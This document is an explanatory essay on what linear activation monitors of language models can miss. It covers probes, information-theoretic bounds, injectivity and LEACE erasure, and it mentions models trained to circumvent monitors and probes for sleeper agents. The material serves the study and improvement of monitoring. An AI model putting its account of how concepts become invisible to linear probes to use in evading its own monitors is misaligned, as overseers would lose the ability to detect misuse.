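# What can be hidden from a linear monitor: geometric and information-theoretic limits

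## What is a linear monitor, and what counts as hiding from it?

A linear monitor is a simple detector that works on the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. It adds them up with fixed weights and flags the input if the total passes a threshold. AI companies use linear monitors or similar detectors to watch large language models (the systems behind chatbots) for signs of misuse. However, a network may be able to use information that no weighted sum of these numbers reveals.

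### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network keeps a separate list for each token. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position for a given input. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and in large language models d is usually several thousand.

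Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describe a transformer's components as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ does this to the activation h at each position:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

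Attention brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network with a nonlinear step, transforms each position separately. Since layers only add to the residual stream, its value at layer 20 is the token's initial encoding plus everything the twenty layers have added. Layer 5's output remains in that sum unless a later layer cancelled it. No operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so a concept can lie along a direction that mixes all of them, and a monitor works better if it uses a weighted sum of all the coordinates than if it uses only one.

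### How a linear probe works

Call the thing to detect the concept, Z. It may be a property of the input (the user wants help with a cyberattack) or of the model's behaviour (the answer is a lie). A linear probe gives each activation a score:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + c

A linear monitor is such a probe used with a threshold. A score above the threshold triggers an action, such as a refusal or a closer check. The activations that score exactly at the threshold form a flat surface (a line in two dimensions), and the monitor flags everything on one side of it.

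To train a probe, one runs the network on examples with known labels, stores the activations, and adjusts the weights w and the constant c until the scores predict the labels as well as possible. This training problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local solution that is worse than the best one. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained probes at successive layers of image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points, and made sure the probes did not influence the network.

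An even simpler method skips the optimisation and sets w to the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues used this method in 2024 on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The contrasting examples could be as generic as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". Although the examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, the detector picked out triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99.

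AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example (concept present) above a random negative one. If three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5, and a value well below that means the probe usually ranks positives below negatives. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an AUROC of 0.30 for an old harmfulness probe after long training, so the probe usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Its scores still carry information, since reversing their sign would give 0.70.

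AUROC depends only on how a monitor ranks inputs, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still fail in use because its threshold is badly set. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

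### Why developers like them

Linear monitors are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so a linear monitor adds only about d multiplications per token. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the language model Llama-3.3-70B to spot conversations in which an answer could do real damage. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models given the same task, with roughly a millionth of the computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) reported a saving of more than 10,000-fold for their cyberattack detectors, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini.

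The best detectors in both projects were not strictly linear. McKenzie and colleagues let theirs learn which tokens to weigh more heavily, but this was only slightly better than averaging linear scores across the conversation. Kramár and colleagues first passed each activation through a small neural network. The results are also not good enough for a monitor to be used alone. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. Probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Both teams got their best results by using the probe as a first filter and passing the uncertain cases to a model that needs more compute.

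A linear probe is also hard to overfit, meaning that it seldom fits quirks of the training examples, provided there are enough of them. A probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers, which is enough to match any labels, even random ones, on d + 1 examples, unless the examples are specially aligned. A perfect training score on 1,000 examples with 4,000-dimensional activations is therefore not evidence of structure in the activations. With many times more examples than dimensions, a linear probe can no longer match random labels, so a high score has to come from such structure. Kramár and colleagues ran 1,000 passes over their training data and saw at most mild overfitting on examples they had held back.

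Bigger probes lose some of this protection. They need more data, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out, and they may "learn the task", meaning they compute the concept themselves instead of finding it in the activation. One check, from Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's success is weak evidence about the model.

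### Encoded, used and detected

If a probe for Z does well, it is tempting to conclude that the model represents Z and acts on it. If the probe does badly, it is just as tempting to conclude that Z is absent. Both inferences run together separate claims:

- Z is *encoded* in an activation if the activation carries information about Z, in any form whatever.
- Z is *used* if the model's output depends on that information, so that changing it would change the output.
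- Z is *detected* if one particular reader, such as a linear probe with given weights, predicts Z from the activation better than chance.

A model can encode a concept and never use it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a résumé-screening model that may represent the applicant's gender without basing its score on it. An activation can also contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. This is why *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probing as a measure of whether information is available, not whether the model causally uses it. Even a claim of availability can be wrong, because the probe may have found a correlate of the concept. For instance, a probe for parts of speech can partly succeed using word frequency alone.

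A model can also encode a concept that a given reader fails to detect. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file in raw hexadecimal. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would warn a person on the savannah in time. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often infer from poor probe performance that the representation lacks the property. Barez and colleagues list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing, because the probe may be too weak.

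Finding out whether a model uses a concept takes an intervention. In amnesic probing, researchers subtract from each activation its component along the probe's direction,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and then let the model carry on from h′. If its performance on some task drops, the removed component contributed to that task (though the subtraction may also have damaged other concepts that share the direction). If nothing changes, little follows, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

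For safety purposes, a concept is hidden from a monitor when the model uses it and the monitor does not detect it. A concept that the model has stopped using does not count as hidden. Researchers have trained models to evade linear monitors while keeping the behaviour that the monitors should have caught, so the limits of such evasion matter.

### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues trained models under penalties computed from the models' own activations, for example to stop an image classifier from relying on a picture's background. They found that whether the penalised concept was still "monitorable" depended on which monitor was meant, so they defined five levels, each of which gives up one more part of the original monitor.

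| Level | Monitor | Kept from the original | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | Direction, probe family, layer, model | These weights no longer track the concept |
| 2 | A linear probe refitted on the current model | Probe family, layer, model | The concept has left this layer or has lost its linear form there |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | Layer, model | The concept has probably left this layer, as far as probes of that kind can settle it |
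| 4 | A probe at another layer | Model | The other layers tested offer no readable form either |
| 5 | A separate model that judges the input or output | Nothing | The text does not give the concept away to that model |

Failure of the original probe is weak evidence of anything. The concept may sit in the same layer, just as readable as before, along a direction that the old weights miss. (A change of direction need not break the old probe, either. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found rotations of up to 35° in models on which the original probes ranked prompts about as well as before.)

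Refitting shows whether a new direction would work. But it requires new labelled examples from the current model, so someone has to know the right answers by other means. Until then, a deployed monitor stays at level 1. Refitting may not require much labelling. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 examples from a new setting markedly improved their probes, although in that case the data had changed rather than the model.

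If the refitted probe also fails, a nonlinear probe can test whether the concept is still present in nonlinear form or is gone. If the nonlinear probe succeeds, it may have learned to compute Z itself rather than read it from the model's representation. This is a serious objection for somebody who wants to know how the model represents Z, and Barez and colleagues advise caution whenever a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails. It matters much less for somebody who only wants an alarm, since an alarm just has to compute Z reliably from the activation. If the nonlinear probe fails, a larger one, or one trained on more data, might still have succeeded.

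Moving to another layer matters because later layers can change the form of what earlier ones wrote. The separate model at level 5 reads the text, not the activations, so its success does not establish that the concept is readable inside the monitored model, as Fel and colleagues point out. Its failure does not settle that question either.

Much of the literature uses the term "obfuscation" when training has spoiled a monitor in this way. Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention", following Sharkey and also Gupta and Jenner, because they think "obfuscation" describes the outcome from the monitor's side and suggests an intent to conceal, while "circumvention" describes what training does to the activations. Training adjusts the network step by step in whatever direction lowers its loss (the measure of error). If a penalty prevents the network from carrying useful information in one way, training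 builds another way to carry it, because doing so still lowers the loss. This process does not require the model to have a plan, and "hiding" from a monitor does not imply one either.

### Four points that no line separates

The gap between a refitted linear probe and a nonlinear one shows up already in two dimensions. Let an activation consist of two numbers, a and b, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. Let the concept be their product, Z = ab. In the picture, each sign marks the value of Z at that corner:

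```
  b = +1      −           +

  b = −1      +           −

            a = −1      a = +1
```

The two plus corners lie at opposite ends of one diagonal of the square, and the two minus corners at opposite ends of the other. If a line separated the classes, one diagonal would lie entirely on one side of it and the other diagonal entirely on the other side. But the diagonals cross at the centre, which would then be on both sides at once, so no line separates the classes. Multiplying the two coordinates separates them, because (+1)(+1) and (−1)(−1) give +1 and the mixed pairs give −1.

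Linear scores also do no better than chance by AUROC. Changing the sign of both a and b leaves Z unchanged but reverses any weighted sum of the two, so the two plus corners get scores p and −p and the two minus corners get q and −q. Whatever the weights, the plus corners score higher in exactly half of the comparisons (counting a tie as half), which gives an AUROC of 0.5. A line can still separate one corner from the rest, so flagging only points with a + b > 1 classifies three of the four corners correctly. Linear guardedness, the exact condition for linear invisibility, therefore uses a convex loss instead of accuracy.

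The activation still encodes Z completely, because a and b together determine Z. Neither number alone helps predict Z. For example, when a is +1, Z is +1 half of the time. Whether a model could use Z in this form depends on whether its later layers can multiply a by b.

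## How much information must the activations carry?

If a model's output reveals a concept, the activations between input and output must carry information about that concept. Information theory sets a minimum number of bits they must carry, however the model is trained. But this information can take any form, including forms that no known probe can read. Drawing conclusions about linear monitors therefore requires a second measure that accounts for what a monitor can read.

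### Mutual information and the data processing inequality

The entropy of a concept, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures in bits how uncertain Z is before anyone looks at the model. A concept that holds for half of all inputs has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that holds for a tenth of them has 0.47 bits. Write A for the activations that a reader can see, and H(Z | A) for the average uncertainty that remains after seeing them. Mutual information is the difference:

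I(Z; A) = H(Z) − H(Z | A)

The mutual information between A and Z is zero when they are independent and equals H(Z) when A determines Z. In the four-point example, where Z is the product of two random signs a and b, each sign alone carries 0 bits about Z, but the pair carries 1 bit.

Now let a network compute an output Y from A. It may make random choices on the way, such as sampling the next token, but it has no other source of information about Z. The data processing inequality then holds:

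I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; A)

Y is computed from A and randomness unrelated to Z, so someone who already has A learns nothing more about Z from Y. A therefore carries as much information about Z as A and Y together, which is at least as much as Y carries alone.

Apply this to a transformer cut at some layer. If A comprises everything that the later computation can read at that layer, A must carry at least as much information about Z as the output reveals. Suppose Z holds for half of all inputs, and someone who sees only the output can guess Z correctly 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. Writing H(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p, the uncertainty left after the guess is

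H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

The guess therefore provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about Z. Since the guess comes from the output and the output comes from A, the activations carry at least that much. The minimum is 0.03 bits at 60% accuracy and 0.92 bits at 99%. It is higher when the errors are uneven. For example, if all the errors fall on inputs where Z is present, the minimum at 90% accuracy is 0.61 bits.

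An output can also depend on Z without revealing it. For example, a model might answer "yes" exactly when Z matches a random bit K elsewhere in the prompt. Flipping Z then flips every answer, but the answers alone carry 0 bits about Z. A reader who knows K can still recover Z from the answer, so by the inequality the activations must carry 1 bit about Z given K.

### The same bound in terms of accuracy

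Bits are an awkward unit for somebody who wants to know how well a monitor could do. A second version of the bound uses total variation distance, which *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let P₁ be the distribution of A when Z is present and P₀ its distribution when Z is absent. Then the best possible reader of A has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives) of

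½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) applies this classical identity to monitors for data leaks between users of a shared server. The paper also describes the reader that attains it, which flags every case that is more probable under P₁ than under P₀.

Suppose a model opens its answer with "Sorry" for 85% of prompts when Z is present and for 5% when it is absent. These frequencies differ by 0.8, so the total variation distance between the two output distributions is at least 0.8. Like mutual information, this distance cannot increase under further processing, so the distance between P₀ and P₁ is also at least 0.8. Hence some reader of the activations has a balanced accuracy of at least 90%. One such reader runs the rest of the network and flags the input if the answer opens with "Sorry", which is correct for 85% of the positives and 95% of the negatives.

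This reader is right 90% of the time if Z holds for half of the inputs. If Z holds for only one input in a thousand, the reader raises about 59 false alarms for every true one, so the guarantee is not enough to make it a usable alarm for rare behaviour.

A monitor can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. According to *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an ideal monitor that reads both the text and the activations is never less accurate than an ideal monitor that reads only the text. It can be much more accurate only if the activations carry much information about the target that the text lacks.

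### All positions, and some reader

Both bounds have a catch that matters a great deal for actual monitors. They apply to everything later computation can read, and attention can fetch information from any earlier token. At layer 20, A therefore includes the residual stream at every position up to the current one, which may be thousands of vectors. A monitor that looks at the last token's vector could miss a concept that sits ten tokens back, waiting for attention at layer 25 to fetch it. (For a long answer, the bound applies to one new token at a time, given the text so far.)

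The other limitation is that the bounds guarantee only that some reader exists. That reader may have to multiply coordinates, or do something far more complicated. Finding it may take more labelled examples than anyone has.

### Different prompts give different vectors

In theory, the problem with positions goes away. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a language model's map from prompts to last-token vectors is injective, meaning that two different prompts never produce exactly the same vector. The last token's vector then determines the entire prompt and every concept that depends only on the prompt.

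The theorem covers transformers in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, with a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. All components must be real-analytic, a strong smoothness condition. Common activation functions such as GELU satisfy it, but ReLU does not because it has a kink at zero. The initial weights must be drawn from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

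The proof uses the squared distance between the last-token vectors of two different prompts, as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Training does not undo this separation, because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of weight space but, outside a set of measure zero, cannot flatten it onto a thinner set. Hand-made weights can still produce collisions. For example, if two tokens have identical embeddings (the vectors the network starts with), swapping one for the other does not change the last-token vector.

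The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), which extends the result to individual layers, notes that in finite-precision arithmetic the weights lie on a grid, so the argument about training no longer strictly applies. Exact injectivity must also fail for long prompts, because there are more of them than possible activation vectors. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token adds about 17 bits to the number of possible prompts, so prompts of more than roughly 3,900 tokens outnumber the available vectors and some of them must collide. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, though, so the count does not show that collisions between real texts are common.

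Experiments suggest that collisions are rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models and found no collisions. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, continued each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding none. Rounding the weights to 4 bits also produced no collisions. Rounding the activations is a harsher test because it merges nearby vectors directly. In that test, von Strauss found no collisions at 8 bits and a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

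In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues measured between the activations of two prompts was 0.001, compared with 0.62 in the last layer. Von Strauss shows that an error of half the smallest distance is enough to make two prompts indistinguishable, so reading the first layer may require accuracy to within 0.0005.

Nikolaou and colleagues also used injectivity to recover prompts. Their algorithm recovers tokens from left to right. For token t, it appends candidates to the t − 1 tokens already recovered, runs the model on each resulting sequence, and keeps the candidate whose vector matches the observed vector at position t. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. However, it requires the vectors at all positions. The theorem makes recovery from the last vector alone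 possible in principle, but doing so efficiently remains an open problem.

### Why full information says so little

Injectivity makes the behavioural minimum almost trivial for any concept Z that the prompt determines, because the activations carry all H(Z) bits whether or not the model uses Z and however training has rearranged them. By this measure, no such concept can be hidden. The theorem also holds at initialisation, so a network with random weights carries as much information about Z as a fully trained one.

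Researchers who study language ran into this problem before the injectivity proof. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed that the purpose of a probe is to estimate the mutual information between a representation and a concept. The entropy of the concept minus any probe's average log loss gives a lower bound on this quantity. On this view, one should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. There is also no need to worry that a powerful probe might "learn the task" instead of finding the answer in the representation, because mutual information doesn't distinguish between the two.

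Pimentel and colleagues then assumed that the language model BERT gives every word in every sentence a unique vector, ignoring rounding. The sentence can then be recovered from its vectors, so the data processing inequality applies in both directions, and the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. On this view, a perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and nothing about BERT.

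Pimentel and colleagues' measurements fell well short of that ideal. They trained multi-layer probes in eleven languages to predict parts of speech, once from BERT's vectors and once from fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In English, where the part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits, BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and fastText 0.39. In Turkish, BERT left more uncertainty than fastText (0.36 bits against 0.23), although its vectors contain at least as much information, because the probes had not learned to extract it with the training data available. They concluded that future work should measure how easy information is to extract, but they did not attempt this.

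Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* describes two imaginary boxes that each take in a hard logic puzzle. One prints a unique serial number for each puzzle. The other prints the solution using two made-up words, one for "true" and one for "false", without revealing which is which. Both outputs have the same mutual information with the solution. Yet anyone holding the serial number still has to solve the puzzle, while a few worked examples are enough to work out which word means "true". If only an enormous computation could recover Z from an activation, the activation is like the serial number, and a monitor gets nothing from it.

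### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave a definition of information that depends on the reader. First choose a family V of allowed readers, such as all linear probes. Each reader f looks at A and assigns a probability to each value of Z. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value: 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5, and 3.3 bits for 0.1. The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that any reader in the family can reach or approach:

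H_V(Z | A) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[A](Z) ]

Let H_V(Z | ∅) be the corresponding loss for readers that see nothing and must always give the same probabilities. V-information is the improvement that comes from seeing A:

I_V(A → Z) = H_V(Z | ∅) − H_V(Z | A)

Xu and colleagues require that every reader in the family be able to ignore its input, which a linear probe does by setting its weights to zero. This guarantees that V-information is never negative. V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function, but it can be much smaller if V is restricted. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes a concept in a highly nonlinear form may have high mutual information with it and low V-information. V-information is also easier to estimate for simple families, where the error typically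 shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of examples, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

The four-point example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Let V be the linear probes that turn a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that Z = +1. Opposite corners of the square have opposite weighted sums, so the two scores in each class lie equally far above and below c. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so a pair of scores spread evenly around c costs on average at least as much as giving both corners the score c. No linear probe can therefore beat one that ignores a and b. Since Z is balanced, the best constant guess costs 1 bit, and

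I_V(A → Z) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

Now suppose a layer computes the product m = ab and adds it to the activation as a new coordinate. A probe with the score s = km has an average loss of log₂(1 + e^(−k)) bits. This loss is 0.45 bits for k = 1 and 0.01 bits for k = 5, and it approaches zero as k grows. The new coordinate therefore raises the V-information to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

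### How computation creates usable information

The multiplication increased V-information, although by the data processing inequality it could not have increased mutual information. Mutual information is defined without limits on what the reader can compute, so having the network multiply a and b first adds nothing. A linear reader cannot multiply, so it can use more of the information once the network has computed the product. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages in principle contain the sender's plans, but a reader with limited computing power can learn those plans only after the messages are decrypted.

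If a layer only multiplies the activation by a matrix, any linear probe after it is equivalent to a linear probe before it with different weights. The layer therefore cannot make a concept more linearly readable, so any such improvement must come from the network's nonlinear steps.

They can also do the reverse. Replacing the pair (a, b) with (a, ab) loses no information, because multiplying the two new numbers gives b back. Linear V-information about the product rises from 0 to 1 bit, and linear V-information about b falls from 1 bit to 0. The step makes the product visible to linear monitors and hides b from them, though a reader without limits could recover both before and after it.

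For this reason, the 0.53-bit minimum has no equivalent for linear readers. A model's output may reveal Z with 90% accuracy even when the linear V-information about Z at some layer is zero, if later layers perform the nonlinear computation needed to extract it. Fel and colleagues observed something close to this in an image model, where linear probes could barely read a concept at one layer but could read it again within two layers.

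### Conditional probing

V-information also helps with a more practical question, namely how much an activation adds to what a simpler source already reveals. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline B, such as the network's input layer, and another on B and the activation together. The difference in their losses estimates the conditional V-information:

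I_V(A → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, A)

The usual comparison of a probe on A alone with a probe on B alone can mislead. For example, a representation that encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "record" would predict parts of speech less accurately than a list of each word's most common one, even though it contains exactly the information the list lacks. Conditional probing measures this added information. When Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to the language model RoBERTa, they found that deeper layers kept the part-of-speech information that was missing from the input layer. The decline in earlier comparisons came from losing information that the input layer already provided.

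For a monitor, B could be the text or the score of an existing probe, and the method would show whether a new probe adds anything. But it only measures information that its family of probes can use. Let B be the sign a, the activation be the sign b, and Z again be their product. Given a, the sign b determines Z, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe on the pair still does no better than one on a alone, so linear conditional probing gives 0 bits.

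## When is a concept invisible to every linear probe?

A linear probe does no better than a constant guess, as measured by a convex loss, exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved this in *LEACE* (2023) and derived the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. Accuracy and AUROC can still be above chance after such an edit, and the guarantee covers only the data on which the averages are equal.

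### Why equal means defeat every linear probe

Suppose the concept Z divides inputs into k classes. A linear predictor gives an activation h one score per class, each a weighted sum of h's coordinates plus a constant, and a loss function measures how badly the scores fit the true class. The loss is convex if the loss of the average of two sets of scores is never greater than the average of their losses. Log loss and squared error are both convex. An activation linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best predictor that gives every input the same scores.

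Let p_j be the frequency of class j, μ_j its mean activation, and μ the mean over all inputs. Belrose and colleagues show that linear guardedness is equivalent to each of these conditions:

- Every class mean μ_j equals μ.
- Every coordinate of h has zero covariance with every class label (a variable that is 1 in that class and 0 elsewhere).
- Every linear score has the same average in all classes.

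The three conditions are equivalent. The covariance between h and the label of class j is p_j(μ_j − μ), which is zero exactly when μ_j = μ. The average of a linear score over a class is the score of the class mean, so equal class means give equal average scores. Conversely, if every linear score has the same average in every class, the class means are equal, because each coordinate of h is itself a linear score.

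When all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average score. For example, suppose two inputs from the positive class score 3 and −1. Their log losses are 0.07 and 1.89 bits, or 0.98 on average. If both had the average score of 1, each loss would be 0.45 bits. By the same inequality, replacing every input's score with its class's average never raises a predictor's average loss. Since the predictor is linear, this average is the score of the class mean. If all classes have the same mean, every input then gets the same scores, so the result is a constant guess whose average loss is no higher than the original predictor's.

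In the other direction, unequal means always give some linear predictor an advantage. Take two classes, with Z equal to 1 or 0, and let p be the frequency of Z = 1 and δ = μ₁ − μ₀ the difference between the means. The best constant guess under log loss gives Z = 1 the probability p. Add t(δ·h) to its score. As t moves away from zero, the average log loss (with natural logarithms) changes at the rate

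E[(p − Z)(δ·h)] = −p(1 − p)‖δ‖²

This is negative unless δ is zero, so a small positive t lowers the loss. Checking log loss is therefore enough for all convex losses. If the linear V-information is zero, the means are equal, and no linear probe can beat a constant prediction under any other convex loss. The weights in this argument are those of the difference-of-means probe, so even that simple probe detects any departure from linear guardedness, given enough data.

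### The smallest edit that equalises the means

An affine edit multiplies the activation by a matrix P and adds a constant. Its effect on the covariance between h and Z is to multiply it by P, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when P maps every vector μ_j − μ to zero. Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. LEACE is the edit r with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(h) − h‖²:

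r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

W is the inverse square root of Σ, the covariance matrix of h over all classes. Multiplying the activations by W whitens them, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. Q projects onto the space spanned by the whitened differences W(μ_j − μ), and W⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE centres the activation, whitens it, picks out the part in which the class means differ, undoes the whitening on that part and subtracts the result from the original activation.

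The k vectors μ_j − μ sum to zero when weighted by class frequency, so they span at most k − 1 dimensions, and LEACE removes no more than that. For a yes-or-no concept, this is one dimension out of several thousand. Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with an older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the direction of its weights. To erase 18 parts of speech from a layer of the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

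With two classes, and assuming that Σ is invertible, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ

The vector w gives, up to scale, the weights of the linear probe that minimises squared error. LEACE moves each activation parallel to the line through the two class means until this probe's score equals its average over all activations. INLP moves activations along w, which in general does not make the class means equal.

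### A worked case

Take two equally common classes with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. Pooling the classes adds 1 to the variance of x₁, because the class means lie at distance 1 from the overall mean, so

Σ = [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

The difference between the means is δ = (2, 0), and Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −0.5). The two-class formula then gives

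r(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − (x₁ − 0.5x₂), x₂) = (0.5x₂, x₂)

Both classes now have mean (0, 0). The edit changes only the first coordinate, and its mean squared size is

E[(x₁ − 0.5x₂)²] = 2 − 2(0.5)(0.5) + (0.25)(1) = 1.75

Setting x₁ to zero would also equalise the means, but with a mean squared change of E[x₁²] = 2. LEACE changes x less by replacing x₁ with 0.5x₂, the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂. This still equalises the means because x₂ has the same mean in both classes. In general, LEACE replaces each coordinate with the closest linear score that has no covariance with Z. Since it solves this problem separately for each coordinate, weighting some coordinates' changes more heavily would not alter the answer.

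Deleting the probe's direction works much worse in this case. With w = (1, −0.5), the subtraction used in amnesic probing leaves a difference of (0.4, 0.8) between the class means. If the classes are Gaussian, the best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.95 before this edit, and a refitted probe still reaches 0.70 after it.

Someone who knows the class of every input can make an even smaller edit than LEACE does by shifting each class so that its mean equals the overall mean. Belrose and colleagues call this Oracle LEACE. In the worked case, it moves every activation a distance of 1, so the mean squared change is 1. Ordinary LEACE needs labels only for fitting and can then edit unlabelled activations.

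Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After the edit, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, while a profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. RLACE, which searches for a projection by gradient descent, came close to the same result but took about a hundred times as long.

### Accuracy above chance with equal means

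Classes with equal means can still differ in many other ways, such as in their variances and correlations. Fel and colleagues found that a quadratic probe could recover a concept from such differences after LEACE in a vision model. Even a linear rule can use some of the remaining differences.

The loss that corresponds to accuracy is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, however far the score is from the threshold. This loss is not convex, so the Jensen argument does not apply to it. In the four-point example (Z = ab), both class means are at (0, 0), but the rule that answers Z = +1 only when a + b > 1 is right 75% of the time.

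This rule has a high log loss because of its one mistake. As a probe, the rule has the score s = a + b − 1, which is −3 at the corner (−1, −1), where Z is +1. The loss at that corner is 4.4 bits, which brings the average over the four corners to 1.44 bits, more than the 1 bit of a constant guess. Training a probe with log loss would not find this rule, although a developer might prefer it as an alarm because it catches half of the positives and never raises a false alarm.

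### AUROC above chance with equal means

Every linear score in the four-point example has an AUROC of 0.5 because the square is symmetric. Equal class means alone don't guarantee this. For example, a linear score could be 0 for every negative and, for positives, −1 with probability 3/4 and 3 with probability 1/4. The positives average −3/4 + 3/4 = 0, so the class means are equal. But if we reverse the sign of the score, a random positive scores above a random negative three times out of four, so the AUROC is 0.75.

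A score that training misses can have an AUROC arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose the negatives score 0, and the positives score −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01. The positives' mean is again 0, but the reversed score has an AUROC of 0.99, and its balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 99.5%. Training misses this score because a convex loss penalizes errors on the rare extreme positives so heavily. Removing those positives from the training set would expose the concept, because the remaining positives all score −1 and an ordinary linear probe would learn the correct sign. Its AUROC on the full data would still be 0.99.

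A refitted probe is a limited check on whether erasure has worked. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that after LEACE, a probe trained to the optimum with a strictly convex loss such as log loss gives every input the same score. Its AUROC on the data used to fit LEACE is therefore guaranteed to be 0.5, so the result is no evidence about new data. It also doesn't rule out other linear scores with a higher AUROC.

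### New samples and changed data

LEACE computes its means and covariances from a sample, so they differ somewhat from the true values, though the difference may not matter if the sample is large enough. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) applies LEACE to a numerical concept, the spatial extent of an astronomical object. For numerical concepts, LEACE's guarantee covers only squared error. On the fitting data, the paper reports a largest remaining covariance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. On held-out data, a refitted linear probe explained about 0% of the variance in the concept, compared with 90% before erasure.

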